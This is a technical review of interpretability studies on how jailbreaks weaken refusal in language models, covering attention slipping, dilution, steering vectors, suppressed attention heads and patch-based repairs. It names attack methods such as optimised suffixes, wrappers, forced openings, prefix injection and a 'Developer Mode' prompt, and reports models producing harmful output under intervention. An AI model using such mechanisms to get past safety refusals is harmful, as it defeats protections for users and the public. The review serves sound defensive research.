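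Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether wrapper attacks and many-example attacks also draw attention away from the request, but these attacks offer no comparable series from failure to success. So they took finished attacks and replaced a random 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the attack text with the placeholder "x", leaving the request unchanged. They did this with GCG suffixes, automatically generated wrappers, and eight invented exchanges placed before the request. For all three, the more of the attack text remained, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. They named this pattern "attention slipping" and call it universal.

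The result's main strength is its breadth, since no other attention study described here covers three forms of attack on four models. The masking test also keeps the amount of attack text roughly constant. But replacing the text with placeholders removes both its content and its effect on attention, so the attack should fail under every account of jailbreaks. Ordinary text might also attract more attention than placeholders without making any attack succeed. A test that replaced the attack text with irrelevant but meaningful sentences would have been more informative.

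Another weakness of the attention rate is that it treats all heads alike. A head whose attention to the request falls from 0.01 to 0.003 has the same rate as one whose attention falls from 0.6 to 0.18, although the second drop is 60 times as large. Most heads probably have little to do with refusal. The eight heads in the Qwen experiment were a better sample in this respect, because the researchers chose them for what they write along the refusal direction.

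In wrapper and many-example attacks, the attack text can change the request's own keys, so changed content could cause the attention slipping. Hu and colleagues did not test which change comes first, but they built a defence on the assumption that lost attention is the problem.

### Could dilution explain the loss of attention?

The falls in attention might reflect nothing more than dilution by longer prompts. The measurements on Gemma2-9B allow a rough estimate. Call the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the original tokens $Z$ and the sum for the suffix $S$. If the original scores stay the same, adding the suffix multiplies the request's attention by

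$$\frac{Z}{Z+S}.$$

At the start of optimisation this factor was about 0.8, so $S$ was a quarter of $Z$. By the end it was about 0.3, so $S$ was two and a third times $Z$. $S$ therefore grew about 9.3-fold relative to $Z$ with the same number of suffix tokens, which is equivalent to raising every suffix token's score by $\ln 9.3 \approx 2.2$ points. The medians do not describe any single head, and the suffix may also have lowered the request's scores by changing the query. Still, suffix length can explain at most the initial drop to 0.8, because the much larger drop that followed happened with the length unchanged.

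The random suffixes tested on Qwen 1.8B also count against dilution as the explanation, as do the similar lengths of the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues compared. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) put the same families of wrappers around harmful and harmless requests, and used attention to a fixed point in the system region to score each prompt for harm. Their reported effects imply that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised that of harmless requests by about 0.03. Dilution should have lowered both scores. The comparison isn't decisive, because harmless requests may have started with scores too low to fall much further.

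A forced opening allows a more direct test. If it worked by diluting attention, blocking the same amount of attention anywhere should help the model refuse. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the forced words, refusal rose by 21 percentage points. Blocking the same amount elsewhere had no comparable effect, so it matters which tokens the model attends to.

Kwon's result does not fully support the redirection view either, because most attacked replies still did not become refusals under the block. Kwon also ran the block on a base model, which has had no safety training, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Much of a forced opening's influence therefore comes from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the preceding text, which has little to do with attention leaving the request.

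Very long harmless text may weaken refusal simply by diluting attention to the harmful request. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that when Qwen3-14B produced 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of harmless reasoning alongside a harmful request, relative attention to the request fell as the reasoning grew longer, mainly in layers 15 to 35 and in certain heads. It attributes weaker refusal to this fall. By contrast, 200 harmless tokens only slightly weakened the harm detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. The difference in length could explain much of this gap, although the results are not directly comparable because the second study used different models and measured a detector's accuracy.

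Dilution is therefore an alternative to the claim that attack tokens attract attention in some special way, though a weak one for short optimised suffixes. It is compatible with the broader claim that a model may fail to refuse because the relevant heads attend too little to the request. Dilution by thousands of harmless tokens would be one way for that to happen.

### Diverting a head compared with deleting it

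If refusal depends on which tokens certain attention heads attend to, disturbing their attention should impair refusal even without a jailbreak. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in two ways in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. One method made a head attend equally to every available token. The other kept the attention weights but shrank the head's output almost to zero, effectively deleting the head.

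Flattening a single head in Llama-2-7B raised the average share of harmful requests that the model answered from 4% to 64%. The researchers then disturbed groups of one to five heads, chosen for their effect across a whole set of requests:

| Test set | How the heads were chosen | Increase after flattening attention | Increase after shrinking output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | For the whole set | 68 points | 2 points |
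| JailbreakBench | For the whole set | 63 points | 0 points |
| MaliciousInstruct | For each request | 46 points | 22 points |
| JailbreakBench | For each request | 50 points | 30 points |

The figures are average increases, in percentage points, in the share of harmful requests answered. Flattening caused a larger increase in every row, though the gap narrowed when Zhou and colleagues chose the heads separately for each request. The top ten heads also overlapped little between the two methods, so the rows may not compare the same heads. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increases, because disturbing the safety heads had little effect on ordinary question-answering and reasoning tests. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, likewise found that diverting the attention of certain heads weakened refusal more than deleting those heads did.

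This evidence for redirected attention is less clear than it first appears. A deleted head contributes nothing to refusal, and neither does a head that attends only to neutral tokens. A head with flattened attention still attends slightly to the request. If the only loss were the head's direct contribution along the refusal direction, diverting its attention to neutral text could therefore do no more damage than deleting it.

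The extra damage must have another source. The diverted head might write something that makes refusal less likely. Or later layers might compensate for a missing output but fail to correct a misleading one, which is close to Srivastava and Panda's explanation. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that redundancy hides the importance of some deleted heads. Under either explanation, the damage depends on what the head writes after its attention has moved. The experiments therefore fit an attack that moves attention to text with its own effect on refusal better than one that only draws attention away.

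Zhou and colleagues also replaced the attention parameters of a safety-trained model with those of its base model, which had not yet had safety training. The combined model was almost as safe as the safety-trained one. Safety training seems to rely on attention patterns the model had already learned, which may be one reason text unrelated to safety can interfere with them.

### When the attack text comes first

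The evidence for redirected attention is weaker for attacks that put their text before the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared GCG text placed before and after the request. On Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded on 35% of requests when the text came before and 40% when it came after. In successful suffix attacks, the later layers attended more to the attack text, as in the other studies. In successful prefix attacks, most layers attended mainly to the request, and only the earlier layers attended more to the attack text.

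This is a serious problem for any claim that successful attacks always draw attention away from the request. It doesn't rule out a change in a few important heads, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the opening of the reply and averaged it within each layer. If one head shifted its attention away from the request at the template tokens, that shift could easily disappear in such an average.

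The redirection may instead happen earlier in the prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the request's tokens attend too much to the wrapper around them. If so, they would take in information from the wrapper before the template tokens attend to them. The heads at the end of the prompt could then attend fully to the request and still pick up less of the information that leads to refusal.

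## The case that attacks change what is written

The opposing view is that a model complies because the vectors in its residual stream have changed, regardless of where its attention heads attend. A head at the last template token might give the request its usual share of attention and still write little along the refusal direction, because the tokens it attends to now carry different information. MLPs can also contribute to this change in the residual stream.

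*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that harmful wrappers drew attention just as strongly when the model refused as when it complied, which fits the view that attacks change what is written. However, the main experiment supporting this view uses steering instead of jailbreak prompts.

### Steering with frozen attention weights

Cheng and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They subtracted it from or added it to the residual stream at one layer in each model (layers 15, 12 and 20, respectively), at every token of the prompt and the reply. Subtracting it raised the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from 4% or less to between 80% and 85%. Adding it made the models refuse nearly all of 100 harmless requests.

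To test whether the vector works by moving attention, they replaced the steered run's attention weights in every layer, at each step of the reply, with weights saved from an unsteered run on the same text. The vector could still change what the heads wrote, but not which tokens they attended to.

The researchers froze the values, the vectors that the OV circuit reads out, in the same way. They also ran two narrower tests that removed only the vector's direct effect. In one, they subtracted the vector from the input to each head's values, and in the other, they subtracted it from the input to each MLP. Both tests left in place any changes that earlier components had made in response to the vector.

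| Intervention during steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% | 83% | – |
| Attention weights frozen | 74% | 70% | 70% | 8.83 points |
| Values frozen | 6% | 25% | 33% | 64 points |
| Direct effect on values removed | 20% | 47% | 37% | 47 points |
| Direct effect on MLPs removed | 57% | 9% | 50% | 45.17 points |

The model columns give attack success on the harmful requests. The last column gives the loss of steering effect in percentage points, averaged over the three models and both tasks (removing refusal and inducing it).

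Freezing the attention weights reduced steering's effect more when the aim was to remove refusal, the task that resembles a jailbreak. Steering had raised attack success by about 81 points on average, and freezing the weights cut that gain by about 11 points, or one seventh. Attention plays some part, but most of the effect remains when the weights are frozen. The saved weights came from an unsteered model reading a reply that the steered model had begun, so they still include any shift of attention that the new opening itself causes.

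The losses overlap, because a change in what an MLP writes also changes what later heads read. The results also differ between models, which the averages don't show. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the direct effect on MLPs cut attack success by 76 points, more than freezing all the values did. The OV circuit therefore accounts for only part of the effect, and Cheng and colleagues did not examine in detail what the MLPs do with the vector.

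A separate analysis, which estimated how much each connection between components contributes to steering, gave similar results. In Llama 3.2 3B, 58% of all possible connections lead into attention queries, but only 5.7% of the 1,000 most important ones do. Of those 1,000, 1.8% lead into keys, 31.9% into values and 52.8% into MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B, none of the 100 most important connections led into queries or keys.

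### What a head makes of the steering vector

When a steering vector $s$ passes through the OV circuit of head $h$, it produces another vector, which Cheng and colleagues call the steering value vector:

$$\mathrm{svv}^h(s) = W_{OV}^h\,(\gamma \odot s).$$

Here $\gamma$ holds the fixed weights of the rescaling step before attention, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The formula does not depend on the prompt. Subtracting the vector from the input to the values removes exactly this contribution and causes a loss of 47 points, nearly three quarters of the loss from freezing the values altogether.

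The researchers compared these vectors with the vectors the model uses to predict each word in its vocabulary. For one head in Gemma 2 2B, the closest words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The steering vector used for this result was trained, not computed from averages. When the researchers examined it directly, they found unrelated fragments such as "httphttps". They picked the displayed words by hand from the top 20 for each head, so the words are illustrations more than measurements. Still, the examples suggest that a head can turn a vector with no obvious meaning into content related to refusal.

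The steering value vector also helps explain why freezing the attention weights mattered so little. Leaving out the rescaling, a head that reads steered states writes

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}(x_j + \alpha s) = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\,x_j + \alpha\, W_{OV}\,s ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. The last term has no attention weights in it, because the vector is the same at every position and the weights sum to one. Wherever the head reads, it finds the steering vector. Rescaling changes how much of it the head writes, but not the direction.

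### Why prompts may act differently

An attacker who can only write text cannot add the same vector at every position, and attention matters far more when a change is confined to one part of the prompt. If steering lowers the refusal content of every position by 1.2, a head's contribution to refusal falls by 1.2 whether it gives the request 80% of its attention or 20%. If an attack instead adds text with a refusal content of −1.2 and changes nothing else, that text contributes −0.12 when it gets a tenth of the head's attention and −0.6 when it gets half.

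Uniform steering is also a poor way to move attention in the first place. The score between two steered positions, with the strength included in $s$, is

$$(x_i+s)^{\top}W_{QK}(x_j+s) = x_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j + s^{\top}W_{QK}x_j + x_i^{\top}W_{QK}s + s^{\top}W_{QK}s .$$

If we ignore rescaling and position encoding, the last two terms are the same for every $j$. The softmax cancels anything that raises all the scores equally, so only the second term can shift attention. This limit doesn't apply to text that changes some positions and not others.

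The experiment also cannot test for redirection in layers 1 to 14, because a steering vector added at layer 15 cannot affect attention in those layers. In the example that Ben-Tov and colleagues traced through Gemma2-2B, the request's share of the attention output had already begun to fall at around layer 7. Cheng and colleagues steered the same model at layer 15, so their vector may replace the result of an earlier shift in attention. If so, freezing the later attention weights would not reveal that shift.

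Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared prompts with steering vectors. They took replies that a model had written under an added instruction, such as one that made it sycophantic, and ran the model on the same replies with the instruction removed from the prompt. The difference in internal states between the two runs gives the instruction's effect on each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, this effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas a standard steering vector pushes equally at every token. Steering methods they trained to imitate this uneven pattern outperformed existing ones on three benchmarks. They did not study jailbreaks, but attack text, like an added instruction, can affect the reply only through attention.

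The freezing experiment therefore shows that a model can lose most of its refusal while its attention weights stay almost the same, but it does not show that attack prompts work this way.

### Different routes to the same loss of refusal

A defender of the view could reply that the effect on the refusal signal matters more than how it is produced. If jailbreaks and steering both weaken this signal near the end of the prompt, the components that read it should respond similarly to both.

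There is good evidence that suffixes have this effect. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models. They measured how far each suffix pushed the model away from refusal,

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = r^{\top}x_{\text{plain}} - r^{\top}x_{\text{suffix}},$$

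where $r$ is the refusal direction and the two states come from the end of the prompt without and with the suffix. A strong push was the main characteristic of suffixes that also worked on requests they were not made for. Shifts at right angles to the refusal direction played a smaller part that varied between models. Requests that activated the refusal direction less to begin with were easier to jailbreak.

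Subtracting the refusal direction is therefore a reasonable imitation of the effect a suffix has had by the end of the prompt. But like any measurement along the refusal direction alone, it can't show how the suffix produces that effect.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, take the comparison further. They treat a model's behaviour as a belief about which of two concepts applies, for example a psychopathic persona $c$ or its absence $c'$. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after reading the text $x$ are

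$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')} .$$

In their account, steering changes the first term on the right, the prior odds, and examples in the prompt add evidence to the second, so the two effects should add up. The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers, including three sets of harmful personas from earlier work on many-example jailbreaks. Their formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

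The result explains why steering and many-example attacks can substitute for each other. Adding a few more examples can push the model past the same threshold as steering it slightly more strongly. But the formula's only inputs are the number of examples and the steering strength, so it would fit just as well if the examples worked through redirected attention and steering did not. Answering yes-or-no questions about a persona is also a much simpler behaviour than complying with a harmful request.

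A theoretical account leaves the same question open because it treats attention as a single operation, without separating attention weights from values. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, study small changes to a prompt's vectors that move the model from refusing to answering without altering its reading of the request as harmful. They prove that such changes split exactly into contributions from normalisation, attention, MLPs, the residual connections and a final "terminal" part. The terminal part arises because the direction that separates answering from refusing lies partly outside the directions that carry the model's reading of harm, so an attack can move the model towards answering along that outside part. In successful jailbreaks, the shift towards answering mostly followed the terminal part.

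Jailbreaks also work on models that have no attention weights. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. A prompt attack called prefix injection succeeded on it 98% of the time. The researchers also took a refusal direction from a transformer, rotated it into the state-space model's coordinates and removed it there. The model then answered requests it would otherwise refuse.

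So a jailbreak does not need attention weights as such. It may still need something like them. In a simplified form, Falcon-Mamba updates its state by

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,x_t ,$$

where the step size $\Delta_t$ depends on the current token and controls both how much of the old state fades and how much the new token adds. Attack text with large step sizes could wash out the trace of an earlier request, much as a suffix could draw attention away from it. Bosco and Srinivasan did not test whether the attack works in this way.

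### Repairing individual jailbreaks

Kumar and Ahuja worked with actual jailbreak prompts and looked for the smallest change in the residual stream that would make the model refuse again. They began with 10,800 attacks produced by 35 methods and kept cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the attack. Their method, LOCA, changes one token at a time, along one direction at a time:

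$$\tilde{x} = x + v\,v^{\top}(x_{\text{plain}} - x).$$

Here $x$ is the state of a token in the jailbreak prompt, $x_{\text{plain}}$ is the state of its counterpart in the plain request, and $v$ is a direction of length one. The patch replaces the token's value along $v$ with its counterpart's value and leaves the rest of its state unchanged. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each internal state as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers can often interpret such a direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

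For every token and direction, LOCA estimates how much closer a patch would bring the model's prediction of its first word to its prediction for the plain request. It applies the best patch, recalculates the estimates and repeats this up to 20 times. On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight patches in the early layers was enough to restore a refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, though only from layer 36 onwards, while Qwen 3 8B needed about ten and Gemma 2 2B about twelve. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20 patches.

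The most useful tokens to patch depended on the layer. In layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly chose tokens in the user's message, but by layer 15 it favoured template tokens and punctuation marks. This fits Leong and colleagues' finding that template tokens gather much of the information about a request before the model replies.

The explanations can be specific but hard to read, as with an attack that told Llama to act in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two patches in layer 11 restored refusal. The first, at the template token "assistant", strengthened a direction that is normally active after harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark in the message, weakened a direction associated with requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack suppressed a response to harm and made the request resemble a harmless coding task.

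In layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five patches, which were much harder to interpret. They weakened directions associated with generic text, website newsletters and descriptions of chemical companies. The last patch restored refusal, yet it strengthened a direction that is usually active after harmless questions. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted that direction.

Kumar and Ahuja designed LOCA because they expect different attacks and different kinds of harmful request to rely on different concepts. But they interpreted only this one example in detail and did not measure how much the explanations for different prompts overlap. We can infer from the number of patches that each repair is small, but not whether each jailbreak has its own explanation or many share the same few.

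The repairs should also be interpreted with caution, because LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the reply's first token matches that of the original refusal. In about 10% of Llama's eligible cases, the jailbreak reply already began with the same word as the refusal. One began "I cannot" and then complied. As a check, the researchers had a judge model grade the full replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 patches, and LOCA again did better than the earlier methods.

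A more basic problem is that a patch may restore refusal without undoing what the attack did. Most tokens in a long wrapper have no natural counterpart in the plain request, so LOCA may insert information from the request into a token of the attack text. Matching the message tokens at random worked about as well, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar safety-related information. If so, some patches may add new evidence of harm instead of repairing the evidence the attack changed.

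Kwon's work on forced openings shows that such repairs can mislead. Replacing the model's entire internal state at the start of the reply with the average state from harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, but so did using the average state from harmless prompts. Almost any replacement state seems to disrupt the attack enough for the model to return to refusing. Adding only the direction associated with harm restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size, so the content of this narrower change did matter. LOCA's patches are similarly narrow, but Kumar and Ahuja did not run an equivalent control with states from a harmless request.

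Even with a perfect repair, we could not tell whether attention was involved, because redirected attention in earlier layers may have caused the change that LOCA patches, and the patch may redirect attention in later layers. LOCA shows that jailbreaks depend on a few pieces of written content, which is consistent with both views.

### Freezing attention during a real jailbreak

The missing experiment would apply the freezing method of Cheng and colleagues to prompts that jailbreak a model. For a suffix attack, researchers would replace the attention weights with those from a run with a random suffix of the same length, in every layer and at every step of the reply. Unlike the knockouts of Ben-Tov and colleagues, this would leave the suffix's content in place and let the template tokens still attend to it.

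If the attack still worked after the attention weights from a run with a random suffix were copied into the attacked run, changed content would be enough to explain its success. If the model refused, the attack would need redirected attention, but the suffix's content might matter as well. Suppose a head gives the request 0.76 of its attention and a random suffix 0.05. The request has a refusal content of 2.0 and everything else is neutral, so the head contributes 1.52 towards refusal. An adversarial suffix with a refusal content of −2.0 reduces the request's weight to 0.5 and receives 0.3, which lowers the contribution to 0.4. Copying the random run's weights raises it to 1.42, almost the full amount. But diverted attention alone causes less than half the loss, because the contribution would be 1.0 with the attacked weights and a neutral suffix. The rest of the loss also requires the suffix's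 content.

The opposite test is therefore just as important. It keeps the attention weights from the attacked run and copies in the values from the random run. If the attack still works, it must work mainly by moving attention or through the MLPs. If an attack fails under both tests, it needs its suffix both to attract attention and to write something that weakens refusal.

Both tests would need a control for disruption, because states copied from other runs easily restored refusal in Kwon's experiments. The control could copy the attention weights or values from a second successful attack with a suffix of the same length. If the model also refused then, the copying itself would be breaking the attack.

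## The case that attacks turn a few heads against refusal

One view is that a successful jailbreak weakens refusal mainly by changing the output of a few attention heads. These heads then write less towards refusal, or even against it, while many other heads that contribute to refusal respond to the prompt much as before. Either redirected attention or changed written content could produce this pattern.

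### Tracing refusal back to early heads

The main evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who used 378 pairs of refused requests and successful attacks for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. The attacks included optimised suffixes, wrappers and many-example prompts.

The refusal direction is usually clear in the middle layers but hard to find in the early ones. Yin and colleagues therefore took it from layer 14 of Llama 2 and layer 12 of Llama 3, counting from layer 0, and worked out what earlier heads would have to write to produce it there. Their method relies on a basic fact about matrices:

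$$(Wx)^{\top} r = x^{\top}(W^{\top} r).$$

If a head turns $x$ into $Wx$, then measuring its output along $r$ gives the same number as measuring its input along $W^{\top} r$. Adding up these input directions for all the heads $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives the direction to look for one layer earlier:

$$r^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_h \left(W_{OV}^{(\ell,h)}\right)^{\top} r^{(\ell)} .$$

Repeating this step gives a direction for every layer down to the first. A head's score is the size of its output along its layer's direction, measured at the end of the prompt.

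The calculation is rough because it ignores MLPs and rescaling. The published algorithm also leaves out the residual connection, which would carry an early head's output to the middle layers unchanged, so it counts only routes that pass through an attention head in every layer. The errors add up with each step, so the scores are least certain in the earliest layers, where most of the heads that attacks suppress were found.

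### Heads that fall and heads that rise under attack

For each head, Yin and colleagues compared the scores on harmless prompts, refused harmful requests and successful attacks. They measured how much two distributions of scores, $p_1$ and $p_2$, overlap:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds .$$

The overlap between two score distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A head counted as sensitive to harm if its scores on harmless and harmful prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. If its scores on plain and attacked requests also overlapped by less than 0.5, the attack had changed its behaviour. Yin and colleagues call a changed head "adversarially compromised" (more plainly, suppressed) if its average score fell and "safety-aligned" (strengthened) if it rose.

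| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers examined | 0–14 | 0–12 |
| Heads examined | 480 | 416 |
| Sensitive to harm, little changed by attacks | 43 | 80 |
| Suppressed by attacks | 20 | 21 |
| Strengthened by attacks | 19 | 17 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. In both models, the largest group of harm-sensitive heads was the one that attacks barely changed, which supports the idea that attacks are selective.

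However, the number of suppressed heads depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.4 instead of 0.5, Llama 2 has only eight and Llama 3 only seven. At 0.6, they have 40 and 45. The ranking of heads by overlap hardly changed when the researchers smoothed the distributions differently, so the order seems more reliable than the count.

Yin and colleagues also weakened the strengthened heads during successful attacks. This lowered average activity in the middle-layer heads by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so the strengthened heads supply some of the activity that remains during an attack. The researchers also used this remaining activity to detect harmful prompts. But the attacks had already reduced it by 44% and 28% compared with plain harmful requests.

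### What the attack text contributes

To find out why some heads fall and others rise, Yin and colleagues divided each head's score among the tokens it reads. Let $A_k$ be the attention weight on token $k$, and $c_k$ its refusal content along the head's traced direction. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation over harmless prompts, the token contributes

$$z_k = A_k\,\frac{c_k - \mu}{\sigma} .$$

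Because the weights sum to one, the contributions add up to the head's total score, in standard deviations from its harmless average.

The tokens of the harmful request contributed about the same small amount to the suppressed and strengthened heads, with both medians within 0.15 of zero. The attack text contributed about −1.5 to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones. In a smaller analysis of Llama-3-70B, its contributions were about −4 and +2, respectively.

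The contrast partly results from how the researchers chose the groups. They sorted the heads by whether their total score fell or rose, so if the request contributes equally to both groups, other tokens must account for the difference. The size of the negative contribution is more informative, because it suggests that the suppressed heads end up below their average for harmless prompts, and so that the attack does more than cancel their response to the request.

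The strengthened heads also call for caution, because almost all their extra activity comes from the attack text rather than the request. They may be responding to the wording of that text, such as talk of ignoring rules. Putting the same attack text around harmless requests would test this, but the harmless prompts used to classify the heads were ordinary instructions.

The formula multiplies attention weight by content, as the dominance score of Ben-Tov and colleagues does, so it can't distinguish attack text that only draws attention from attack text that writes against refusal. Suppose a head averages 0.3 on harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Attack text with no refusal content that receives half the attention contributes $0.5 \times (0 - 0.3)/0.1 = -1.5$. Attack text with a content of −1.2 that receives a tenth of the attention also contributes $0.1 \times (-1.2 - 0.3)/0.1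 = -1.5$. The request could also contribute so little because it lost attention. The comparison can't rule this out, since it is between two groups of heads under attack and not between the same heads with and without an attack.

The first layer allows a cleaner test because tokens there have not yet read from one another, so an attack that keeps the request's wording can only move attention or add text with content of its own. Yin and colleagues show that the scores of one suppressed head in this layer of Llama 2 peaked at about 0.3 for plain harmful requests and about −0.2 for successful attacks. The score is a weighted average of the content of the tokens the head reads. Losing attention to neutral text would bring the score closer to zero but not below it, so the head must be reading something that writes against refusal. This is only one head, shown as an illustration, and its score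 depends on the longest chain of approximations. Still, the result fits a head being turned against refusal better than it fits simple diversion.

### Pushing eight heads against refusal

Yin and colleagues then tested whether suppressing these heads is enough to defeat refusal. They gave the models harmful requests with no attack text and changed the suppressed heads' outputs directly. Each head first computes a short vector $o$, which a matrix $W_O$ then expands to the size of the residual stream. The researchers replaced this vector at the end of the prompt with

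$$o' = o - 0.8\,v, \qquad v = W_O^{\top} r^{(\ell)},$$

where $v$ is the head's own version of the refusal direction. They added heads to the intervention one at a time.

| Model | Success with 8 suppressed heads | Success with all suppressed heads | Success with as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.6% | 83.7% (20 heads) | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 99.5% (21 heads) | 4.0% |
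| Llama-3-70B | about 7% | about 98% (62 heads) | – |

Before the intervention, the success rate was about 0% for the two smaller models and 6% for the largest. The change is abrupt in the published examples, where the models still refuse with two altered heads and start to answer with four or five. With four altered heads, Llama 2 declined to write an email that would trick someone into sharing their social security number, then wrote it.

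Eight heads had almost no effect in the 70B model. It took about 40 to reach the success rate that eight produced in Llama-3-8B. These are similar shares of the heads examined, 2.3% and 1.9%, so "a few heads" may be better understood as a small percentage than as a fixed number. The 70B results come from only 40 successful attacks and 50 test requests.

This experiment shows that changing these heads is sufficient to cause compliance. It doesn't show that real attacks succeed this way, because it subtracts refusal content directly instead of letting attack text change the heads. Yin and colleagues say real attacks may also work in other ways. They chose a strength of 0.8 because weaker interventions had negligible effects and stronger ones destabilised the output, not because it matched the fall in refusal content that attacks cause.

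The random heads are a useful control, but the intervention may have changed them less. It lowers a head's score by $0.8\,\lVert v \rVert^2$, which depends on the head's weights. A more demanding control would make equally large changes to the harm-sensitive heads that attacks don't affect. If changing eight of those worked equally well, the experiment would show that refusal is easy to disrupt, but not that attacks target the heads that matter most.

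The reverse experiment would be stronger evidence. It would restore the suppressed heads' normal outputs during a real attack and test whether the model refuses again. Chowdhury and colleagues ran a similar experiment, replacing the outputs of three heads under role-play wrappers, but they found those heads by a different method and did not test whether they are the same as the suppressed ones.

### Competition between safety heads and continuation heads

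In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreaks succeed when attention heads that continue the text outweigh heads that support safety. They added the same agreeable phrase to harmful requests, either inside the user's message or after the marker that ends it, where the phrase becomes the beginning of the model's reply. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B usually still refused when the phrase was inside the message, but complied much more often when it came after the marker. The second placement is a forced opening, the attack that Kwon studied.

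To find the heads responsible, Deng and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces one head's output while holding the other components fixed. They scored each head by

$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jailbreak}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second set of next-token probabilities is from the first. A high score means that the patched model behaves much as it does on the clean prompt. The paper describes putting outputs from the jailbreak run into the clean run, but then a head with no effect would get the highest score. The formula makes sense only for the opposite patch, which puts clean outputs into the jailbreak run.

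In Llama 2, a few heads stood out, particularly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The researchers set the output of each of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero during the attack. They called a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often.

This test defines the two groups, so it can't also confirm that they have opposite roles. Multiplying the heads' outputs by five is a separate check. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2 when the researchers changed three heads of each kind.

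| Test set | No change | Safety heads zeroed | Safety heads × 5 | Continuation heads zeroed | Continuation heads × 5 | Random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 4.4% | 11.2% | 64.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 63.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 92.0% | 58.0% |

Amplifying the heads had the opposite effect to zeroing them on all three test sets, while zeroing random heads made almost no difference. Deng and colleagues built a steering defence on the same idea, and scaling random heads did little there either. These results show that the heads can influence whether the model complies.

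It is less clear how much the continuation heads matter in an ordinary attack. A head with five times its normal output is probably far outside its usual range, so the large effects of amplification show what the heads are capable of rather than their normal role. Zeroing is closer to a test of that role. With all three continuation heads zeroed, the attack kept 70% to 77% of its original success rate, so either most of the tendency to continue the text comes from elsewhere, or other components take over when these heads are zeroed.

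Deng and colleagues also stopped every reply after 32 tokens, roughly two sentences, because a model usually shows early whether it will refuse or continue. A judge model then decided whether the reply gave meaningful harmful help. Few harmful instructions fit into 32 tokens, and the cut-off hides any later switch between refusing and complying, so the success rates are best read as measuring how replies begin.

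The safety heads also seem to do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model to answer only yes or no to whether a request was harmful, so that it could recognise harm without having to refuse. Zeroing the safety heads in Llama 2 cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. Zeroing them in Qwen had no effect, but multiplying their output by five cut recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that these heads help Llama 2 recognise harm and help Qwen refuse, and that amplifying refusal too much interferes with Qwen's answers. The Qwen result could also reflect general disruption from such strong scaling.

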